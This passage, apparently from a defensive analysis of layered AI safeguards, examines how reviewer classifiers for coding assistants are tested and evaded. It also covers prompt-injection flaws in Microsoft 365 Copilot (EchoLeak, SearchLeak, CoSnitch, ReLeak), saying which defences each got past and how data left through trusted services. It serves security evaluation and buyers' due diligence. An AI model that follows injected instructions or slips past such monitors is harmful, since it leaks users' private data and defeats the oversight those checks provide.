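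Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, write the joint rate in a form that separates out the correlation:

M = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Here m₂ is the second layer's overall miss rate, and ρ is the correlation between the two layers' misses. When ρ is zero, only the simple product remains. In the tester study ρ is about 0.09, which most people would call weak, but it removed most of the benefit the person should have added. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a second layer can still be useful when the correlation is positive. It helps if it stops anything that the first layer lets through.

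Different kinds of check may overlap less. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested a set of 174 fixed rules and four language models on 560 actions that a system should block:

| Pair | Miss rates alone | Joint rate if independent | Measured joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and one model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

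One model missed 59 of the 560 actions. The rules missed seven of those 59, close to their overall miss rate, while a second model missed 29, about half. Using models from different companies made little difference, so adding a second vendor's model may not provide an independent check.

Yang also found that a layer's accuracy on its own is a poor guide to what it adds to the other layers. Extra rules for cloud systems cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth, but the models were already catching every additional action those rules caught. The improved rules stopped exactly as much as the old ones when combined with any three of the four models.

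These results don't establish that rules and models fail independently. Yang detected no correlation between their misses in the main data, but the misses overlapped on another team's collection of risky commands. The tests also didn't include an attacker who adapted to the defences. The rules missed 52.9% of harmful actions in an area they weren't written for, so independence is of limited use when one layer is weak.

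That last figure also bears on Willison's complaint that AI-based protection against prompt injection is "non-deterministic by nature". A fixed rule that doesn't cover an action will miss it every time. Ordinary code has the greatest advantage when it removes an ability altogether or restricts a tool to a short list of permitted uses. A list of forbidden commands offers much less, because somebody has to think of each command in advance.

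*Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) describes it as an open question whether the layers of a real agent fail independently enough to provide dependable protection. Alotaibi and Ahmed found reason for caution when they put seven safeguards around small, older models and attacked the assembled system. In every comparison with enough data to tell, more attacks succeeded than separate measurements of the safeguards had predicted. These rates are weak evidence about current products, but the method still applies to them, because testers should attack the whole system that a real attacker would face.

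### What the checks cost

Each check also stops some harmless work. If a check wrongly blocks a share f of harmless calls, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block in a session of n calls is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Anthropic measured a 0.4% false-block rate for auto mode in March. If errors are independent across calls and checks, a session of 200 calls at that rate has a 55% chance of at least one false block, compared with 18% for 50 calls and 87% for 500. Adding a second check with the same error rate would raise the chance for 200 calls to 80%.

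A second check causes hardly any extra interruptions if it wrongly blocks the same calls as the first, but it adds hardly any protection if it misses the same harmful calls. When pairing two similar models causes few extra interruptions, this may therefore be partly because the second blocks few calls that the first allows.

Real sessions may be interrupted less often than the formula suggests. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions included a block, whether correct or false. The formula would give that rate for sessions of only about 26 calls. Gusto's sessions may be short, or its false blocks may cluster in a few awkward tasks, but the published figure doesn't show which.

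If a false block ended the session, a 55% chance of interruption would mean that more than half of long jobs failed. Auto mode instead lets the assistant look for a safer way to do the task, so a false block usually leads to a single retry, according to Anthropic. For example, if the reviewer blocks the assistant from deleting a folder, the assistant may be able to move the files aside and carry on.

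Auto mode asks the user after three consecutive blocks, a limit that fits this design well. If false blocks were independent, the chance of the reviewer wrongly blocking any particular three calls would be 0.4% cubed, or about one in 16 million. A run of three blocks therefore nearly always has a common cause. Either the assistant keeps trying something it shouldn't, or the reviewer has misjudged the whole task, and both are good reasons to involve a person.

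### Two outside tests of auto mode

Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to measure how well coding assistants resist prompt injection. The testers wrote 72 scenarios, kept them from Anthropic and ran each one ten times. In real use, a successful attack would have caused serious harm such as financial fraud or the loss of sensitive data.

| Assistant | Setting | Attacks that succeeded |
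|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models | No permission checks | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Full Access | 19.03% |

None of the 720 attempts succeeded with auto mode on, but this is very little evidence of how well auto mode works. The average success rate was already 0.09% with the permission checks off. The models themselves resisted nearly every attempt, which left auto mode almost nothing to catch, so the test couldn't have distinguished an excellent reviewer from a mediocre one.

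The Codex results are better evidence of what safeguards add, because attacks succeeded more often against the model alone. Moving from Full Access to Auto-review cut successful attacks by about 69%. The reviewer may not account for the whole reduction, since Codex normally combines Auto-review with a sandbox.

The comparison between companies needs some caution. The testers developed the attacks against an older Claude model, Opus 4.7, which wasn't among the models they reported on. They gave both products the same browser tools and left out the safeguards in each company's own browser extension. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the figures.

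The other test aimed to find and fix weaknesses in the reviewer. Over two weeks, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks, along with recommendations. Anthropic then changed the reviewer, mainly by giving it more facts about the project and about where data was going, and Apollo retested it on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to.

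On those unseen attacks, auto mode caught about half of what it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of what it had previously caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The result on unseen attacks is better evidence, because the combined figure includes attacks that Anthropic studied while making the fix.

The 2% of attacks that are newly missed can offset a substantial part of the improvement. Suppose a reviewer misses 120 of 1,000 attacks. If it then catches half of those but misses 2% of the other 880, it gains 60 and loses about 18, nearly a third of the improvement. A company that retested only the old failures would not detect this loss. Anthropic also warns that the 7% applies to attacks designed to find weaknesses and isn't an estimate for ordinary use.

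Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) points out that any such reviewer has to be set to step in either when the assistant writes a risky change or only when it runs or publishes the change. Blocking early stops work that might never have caused harm, while waiting leaves fewer chances to block.

Neither exercise was conclusive. Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack that got past auto mode about 80% of the time. Willison (2026) relays in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that in a few runs Claude noticed the harmful program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the attempt. This false block did real damage because it prevented the safer action.

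Crosley points out in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the attack wasn't among the 72 scenarios, so it doesn't contradict the zero in 720. Each step of the attack looked reasonable by itself, and any check that judges one action at a time can miss an attack like that. The 80% comes from a small number of runs and isn't a general success rate. According to Crosley, Anthropic described auto mode as a best-effort convenience feature and said the real boundary is isolation by the operating system and control of network access. Rehberger recommends much the same, along with monitoring and keeping credentials out of the assistant's reach.

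### A test for the whole system

A company can't borrow these figures for its own assistant, which will have different tools, users and data. It can run a similar test on a copy of the system filled with invented employees. For the reference assistant, the test cases might look like this:

| Kind of case | Example | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Different user roles | An HR officer, a trainee and an officer who has moved to sales ask for the same file | Only the current HR officer gets it |
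| Harmless tasks | Write an ordinary reference and send it | The letter goes out, complete and without a false block |
| Overreaching tasks | "Tidy up her records before she leaves" | The assistant asks what to change and deletes nothing |
| Unseen attacks | Outside testers write emails that the builder hasn't read | No private data leaves, and the officer's task still gets done |

The harmless tasks keep an assistant from passing by refusing everything. Some of them should resemble the harmful cases. If the test includes an email that falsely claims the head of HR has approved a disclosure, it should also include one where the approval is real and recorded.

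The company runs the full set of cases with every layer on, then again with each layer off in turn. Comparing the runs shows how many harmful results each layer was preventing and how much it was hindering harmless tasks. The cases, model version and other settings have to stay the same between runs, or the comparison means little.

Switching off one layer at a time can make useful layers look unnecessary. If the permission system and the context check would both stop the same 40 disclosures, turning off either one changes nothing, and a manager might conclude that neither is needed. The company should therefore also run each layer alone. If each stops the 40 disclosures by itself, one provides a backup for the other, which may be worth paying for. If a layer stops nothing on its own either, the test set may lack the cases it was built for, and the company should check that before removing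 it.

Monitoring needs its own measurements, since it mostly acts after the event. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang suggest measuring the time to detection and whether the company could reverse the change. They also recommend that every test report state what access the attacker had and what counted as success. A single attack success rate can hide the difference between a model writing something it shouldn't have and an assistant sending a file to a stranger.

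Yang's experience shows why the scoring rules need as much care. The models could allow an action, allow it with a warning, block it or refer it to a person. One model missed 1.4% of harmful actions if a referral counted as a catch, and 9.8% if it didn't. The first figure is appropriate when somebody is available to decide. The second is more realistic for an assistant that works overnight with nobody on duty, unless the software holds the action until morning.

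Yang also found that the model that answered wasn't always the one requested. For one model, a different version handled 50 of 112 batches, and in 36 of those the only sign was a version field in each call's record. A tester who doesn't save that field could mistake a change of model for the effect of a layer. The company should repeat the test whenever the model, the tools or the rules change, and reserve some attacks that nobody has used to tune the defences.

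### How much the numbers can prove

A percentage measured on few cases can look precise but be very uncertain. For example, auto mode's 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. Halving that interval's width would take about four times as many cases, or a little over 200.

When a test finds no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is approximately three divided by the number of independent cases. Zero failures in 720 independent cases would give a limit of about 0.4%. However, Trajectory Labs wrote only 72 attacks and ran each one ten times. If each attack either always works or never does, the repeats add no information, so the effective sample is 72 and the upper limit is about 4%.

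The truth is probably somewhere between these two. If k is the number of runs per scenario, s the number of scenarios and r the correlation between runs of the same scenario, the effective number of cases is

n = sk / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The effective number of attempts falls from 720 when r is zero to 72 when r is one. When r is one half, it is about 131, and the upper limit is about 2.3%. Nobody can estimate r from a test in which every attempt failed. The office tasks that Guo and colleagues ran five times each suggest that r can be substantial, since some leaked nearly every time and others rarely did.

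For a company with a fixed budget, this is a reason to write more scenarios before adding more repeats. A few repeats are still useful because they can reveal occasional failures. But if no failures occur, running 300 different scenarios once each puts the upper limit on the failure rate near 1%, while running 30 scenarios ten times each may leave it near 10%.

These limits apply only to attacks of the kind in the test. The 72 scenarios didn't cover Rehberger's attack, so ten thousand more runs wouldn't have revealed it. Before launch, the company should therefore have someone who didn't build the assistant write new attacks against the complete system, and should set its permissions on the assumption that one of them will eventually work.

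## How layered defences have held up in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant inside Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs, where it can read a user's mail, meetings and files. It had 15 million paid seats in February, according to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). It is a useful test of layered defences because Microsoft describes its layers publicly and outside researchers keep trying to get past them. It is also a hard case because it has all three abilities that Willison says are dangerous together.

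### The layers Microsoft documents

According to Microsoft, Copilot acts on the user's behalf and can open only what that user has permission to open. Its search index applies the same permissions, so a document the user can't read should never reach the prompt.

A sensitivity label such as "Confidential" can encrypt a file, and Microsoft says Copilot will summarise an encrypted file only if the user has the rights to view it and extract its contents. When Copilot writes something new from labelled sources, the new document takes their highest-priority label. A company can also write a data loss prevention (DLP) rule that stops Copilot from processing anything with a particular label.

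These limits don't apply everywhere. Collab365 Spaces' *Microsoft details what Copilot can access and retain* notes that Microsoft's guidance, updated in August, lists exceptions for some outside data that reaches Copilot through agents and connectors. Briefly's *Copilot Chat bug bypasses DLP on 'Confidential' email* quotes a warning in Microsoft's documentation that labelled content kept out of Copilot in certain Office programs can remain available to it in Teams and Copilot Chat.

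Microsoft guards against prompt injection with classifiers that look for planted instructions. A user must start or approve any action that could change content or send it out, such as sending an email. Microsoft also says it removes unnecessary routes by which data could leave, and it runs Copilot's code in a sandbox. The last layer is the audit log. Customers with the standard version can keep its records for 180 days, and those with the premium version for a year, or up to ten years if they extend the retention period.

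### Published flaws and their repairs

Since June 2025, security companies have published at least five sets of flaws that could have let an attacker take private data out of a Copilot product. The table compares four of them. ReLeak is a set of three flaws, which Microsoft fixed on different dates.

| Flaw | Made public | Defences that should have stopped it | Time from report to repair | Known real exploitation |
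|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | 11 June 2025 | Injection classifier, removal of links from answers, limits on outgoing traffic | Three to five months (January to May 2025) | None, according to Microsoft |
| SearchLeak | 15 June 2026 | Making answers safe to display, limits on outgoing traffic | Unknown | None, according to Microsoft |
| CoSnitch (consumer product) | 18 August 2026 | Requirement that the user start each request, limits on outgoing traffic | About eight months (December 2025 to 18 August 2026) | None known to its discoverers |
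| ReLeak: running code | 3 December 2026 | Injection classifier, network block on the sandbox | Four to seven weeks (repaired 17 September) | None known to its discoverers |
| ReLeak: created files | 3 December 2026 | Injection classifier, limits on outgoing traffic | 12 to 15 weeks (repaired 11 November) | None known to its discoverers |
| ReLeak: images | 3 December 2026 | Injection classifier, limits on outgoing traffic | 12 to 16 weeks (repaired 15 November) | None known to its discoverers |

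Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, calls EchoLeak the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, meaning one that works without the victim clicking on anything. The startup Aim Security found it and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Microsoft fixed the flaw in May, according to techwormom.pages.dev. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

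*EchoLeak*, a case study (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), lists the defences that failed. The classifier missed the planted instructions, and the software that strips links from answers missed one. The rule limiting which sites the user's browser could contact let the data out because it allowed another Microsoft service that could pass the data on.

SearchLeak, which the data security company Varonis discovered, needed one click. Varonis's report (Taler, 2026) does not give the date the company told Microsoft, so the repair time is unknown. One safeguard worked correctly but too late, making each answer safe only after the browser had begun to display it. Taler recommends applying this protection at the moment of display and reviewing every trusted site that can fetch material from elsewhere.

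CoSnitch, which Varonis also found, affected only Copilot Personal, the consumer version, according to UNU, so it isn't strictly a failure of Microsoft 365 Copilot. It is still relevant to companies because employees may connect work accounts to a personal assistant. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) gives the dates of the report and the repair. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* notes that Microsoft hasn't explained how it fixed the flaw, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the repair is general or narrow. Varonis had earlier found Reprompt, another one-click flaw in Copilot Personal. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that Microsoft learned of Reprompt in August 2025 and repaired it in January 2026.

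Cato Networks, which had bought Aim Security in September 2025, announced the ReLeak flaws in *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* that Cato told Microsoft about them between 29 July and 20 August, but doesn't give a date for each flaw, so the table gives ranges. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) has the same repair dates. Microsoft's injection defences blocked none of the three. Microsoft rated the code flaw critical and repaired it first.

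Microsoft made these repairs on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. This gets a finished repair to everyone quickly. Until then, customers who don't know about a flaw can rely only on whatever general limits they have already set.

### Why user permissions didn't prevent the leaks

In all these cases, Copilot used access that the victim really had. Suppose the HR officer asks Copilot to draft a reference, and a malicious email redirects it to the colleague's disciplinary note. The records system allows the request because it is valid and made on behalf of a current HR officer. Taler writes that the attacker "effectively inherits the victim's access" without signing in.

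The disciplinary note is within what the officer may read (U) and what Copilot has been granted (G), so the intersection rule would exclude it only because it is outside what the task needs (T). None of the layers Microsoft documents appears to work out T for each request. The approval requirement didn't help either, because it covers actions such as sending an email, and in these flaws the data left by routes that the software didn't treat as sending anything.

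Permissions did limit how much one compromised session could reach. Suppose a company has 100,000 documents, of which a trainee may read 2,000 and an HR officer 12,000. Redirecting the trainee's session would give an attacker at most 2% of the documents, and redirecting the officer's would give at most 12%. If Copilot ran on a shared service account that could read everything, either session would expose all 100,000.

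An attacker can email more than one person, though. If R(u) is the set of documents that user u may read, then n compromised sessions can together reach

R(u₁) ∪ R(u₂) ∪ … ∪ R(uₙ)

Ten HR officers with identical access expose the same 12,000 documents as one, but adding a finance director who can read 30,000 different ones raises the total to 42,000. Every session can reach files that the company has shared too widely, so an attacker needs only one victim to get them.

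Microsoft says this limit helps contain the damage from prompt injection, and that is true of what Copilot itself can read. But an inbox can also contain ways into other systems. The Next Web lists one-time login codes and password-reset links among the data SearchLeak could expose, and some of these stay valid for several minutes. The keys in PocketOS's files posed the same problem. A company therefore shouldn't assume that an attacker could eventually reach only what the user's permissions allow.

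### Confidential emails and a failure without an attacker

In early 2026, one of Copilot's layers failed without any attack. Customers reported on 21 January that Copilot Chat was summarising emails labelled confidential, even though their DLP rules should have excluded them. In a service notice of 3 February, quoted by Office365ITPros, Microsoft attributed the problem to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders appeared unaffected. By 10 February Microsoft was rolling out a fix, and GMX later reported that the company had deployed a configuration update worldwide.

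Microsoft told the BBC that its access controls and data protection policies had "remained intact", and that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. In the same statement, reported in Briefly's *Microsoft error sees confidential emails exposed to AI tool Copilot*, Microsoft accepted that Copilot should have excluded this content. The claim about access is plausible, because the users had written the affected emails themselves. But the DLP rule was meant to keep certain material out of Copilot even when the user could read it, and it failed to do so in two folders.

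In the reference letter example, suppose the officer had emailed payroll about the colleague's sick leave and labelled the email confidential. The rule, when working, would have stopped Copilot from using that email to draft the reference. During the fault, Copilot could have used it, and the sick leave might have ended up in a letter to the new employer with no attacker involved. There is no public evidence that anything like this happened.

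The fault also shows that a coding mistake can make a deterministic control give the same wrong answer every time, although such mistakes are easy to test for. After the fix arrived, Office365ITPros tested it by sending a confidential email about an invented "Project Bunny" and asking Copilot about it. Copilot found the email but declined to disclose its contents. Office365ITPros points out that checking the Sent Items folder looks like an obvious test to run before release.

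Customers still can't work out how exposed they were. According to TechInformed, public copies of the notice omit when the defect first appeared, how many customers it affected and how many emails Copilot processed.

### Whether Microsoft has made enough progress

Cato's researchers say that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Discussing SearchLeak in *Microsoft Closes Critical Copilot Attack Path*, McCann (2026) similarly argued that each patch closes one route but leaves the root cause, which is that the model confuses instructions with data.

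This is true, but it sets a rather demanding standard. If David C is right that a complete fix may never come, the classifier's failures show that Microsoft hasn't solved a problem nobody else has solved. A fairer test is whether the limits outside the model have improved, because these are supposed to hold when the model is fooled.

The evidence from Copilot is mixed, and on outgoing traffic it supports the critics. The failure of outgoing limits in every case proves little, because any flaw that lets data out must have got past them. However, the same kind of gap recurred, and that does count against Microsoft. In EchoLeak, SearchLeak and one of the ReLeak flaws, the data left through one of Microsoft's own services. A thorough review of such services after EchoLeak might have found the later gaps. The other two ReLeak flaws used Copilot's abilities to create files and run code, which supports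 Faisal's observation that every new ability is also a new route out for data.

Repairs have not clearly become faster either. Microsoft took three to five months to fix EchoLeak and roughly three to three and a half months to fix two of the ReLeak flaws. It fixed the critical one in under two months, so it may prioritise the most serious cases, but one flaw isn't enough to tell.

Microsoft repaired every flaw, and researchers appear to have found them before criminals did. Copilot also does more than it did in 2025, so if researchers are finding about as many flaws as before, each ability may be better protected than the old ones were. Cato and Varonis have a commercial reason to stress the danger because they sell security products, but Microsoft's repairs confirm that the flaws were real.

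The absence of known victims is reassuring only to the extent that someone could have found them. Microsoft runs the servers and could search its records, so its statements about EchoLeak and SearchLeak carry some weight, although it hasn't published how it checked for victims. Varonis and Cato can report only what they have seen. A customer checking for exploitation of EchoLeak would have had to allow for the gap in Copilot's audit log, which Microsoft didn't close until August 2025.

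The largest gap in the public record is the attacks that failed. If three of Cato's attempts worked, the defences are poor if its team made five attempts and fairly good if it made 500. Microsoft presumably knows how many injections its classifiers block and has some idea of how many they miss, but its account of the layers includes neither figure, nor the flaws its own testers found and fixed before anyone else noticed. The published cases show that an attacker could sometimes get through all the layers, but not how often. They also can't show whether Copilot is safer or less safe than a rival with fewer published flaws, because fewer people may have looked for flaws in the rival.

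### Settings that reduce exposure

A company can't repair Copilot, but it can decide how much a redirected session would find. These are the main settings Microsoft offers:

| Setting | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted access control | Only members of a chosen group can open a site, even if others had permission or a link before | Sessions belonging to members of the group |
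| Restricted Content Discovery | Users can't find the site through Copilot or company-wide search | Users with access can still open the files themselves |
| Restricted SharePoint Search | Limits Copilot and company-wide search to a list of chosen sites | Anything overshared on the chosen sites |
| Labels with encryption | Copilot can summarise a file only if the user has the rights to view and extract its contents | Unlabelled files, and users who have those rights |
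| DLP rule for Copilot | Keeps Copilot from processing items with chosen labels | Unlabelled items, and faults like the one in January |

Office365ITPros recommends that every company with Copilot use both the DLP rule and Restricted Content Discovery, which seems a sensible minimum. Restricted SharePoint Search is off by default, and Microsoft intends it as a temporary measure while a company corrects its permissions. The site settings don't protect mailboxes, so sensitive email still needs labels.

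Hiding the personnel site from Copilot prevents a malicious email from getting Copilot to search the personnel archive, but the officer would have to open the file and type in the dates and job title. For a reference letter, that takes a minute or two. A team that spends all day comparing hundreds of files would lose much more time, so tighter group membership might be the better choice there.

Varonis advises companies to disconnect any outside apps that Copilot doesn't need and to monitor it as they would an employee with broad access. Companies should also check that their monitoring records the relevant events. The last step in exploiting some of these flaws took place on Microsoft's servers, where a customer's own network monitoring would probably have shown nothing unusual. CoSnitch could also leave instructions in the assistant's saved memory, and these survived a password change.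 Someone responding to an incident should inspect the memory as well as cancel the tokens.

The log's retention period limits how far back a customer can investigate, so it is worth checking before an incident. When Cato published ReLeak on 3 December, a customer with 180 days of logs could look back to about 6 June. That covers the time since Cato's first report, but not any earlier months in which the flaws may have existed. The entries for 29 July will expire around 25 January 2027, so a customer who wants to investigate would need to export them before then. Keeping logs for a year would give customers much more time to search.

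An auditor could extend the Project Bunny test by putting a labelled item with an invented name in the inbox, Sent Items, Drafts and a SharePoint site, then asking about each item through Word, Teams and Copilot Chat. A test of the inbox alone would have passed throughout January. Running all twelve combinations every month would also show where the labels don't apply by design, which is easy to miss in the documentation.

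### What to ask a supplier

A buyer should first ask the supplier for a list of every way data can leave the product, including images, links, created files, code and the supplier's own connected services. The list should name the control that covers each route, and the supplier should update the list with each new feature. A supplier that can't produce this list probably hasn't checked every route.

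The buyer should then ask how often each layer fails. For an injection classifier, the supplier should give the miss rate and false-block rate on attacks the developers hadn't seen, written by testers who could adapt to the defences. The supplier should also repeat the test with the classifier switched off, to see how many attacks the remaining layers stop. Reddy and Gujral recommend separating trusted from untrusted text in the prompt and basing access on where information came from. A buyer can ask whether the product does either, and what measurements show that it works.

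Microsoft hired Casaba Security to test nine versions of Copilot, mainly for the flaws on OWASP's list for language models, and says it dealt with the findings promptly. Customers can download a third-party assessment, but its usefulness depends on its date and whether it covers abilities that Microsoft added later. For example, a report from before Copilot could run code wouldn't cover the sandbox.

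For each past flaw, the buyer needs to know when it was reported, when it was fixed, and how the supplier looked for victims, including which logs it searched and how far back they went. A supplier's statement that it found "no evidence of exploitation" means much more if it searched every affected customer's records than if it didn't search at all. The history should also include faults that involved no attacker. Office365ITPros asked Microsoft for a post-incident report on the confidential emails, partly to learn whether the fault had always existed or an update had introduced it. The contract could require the supplier to provide such a report and to tell customers when a protection they rely on stops working, even if customers don't need to do anything to fix it.
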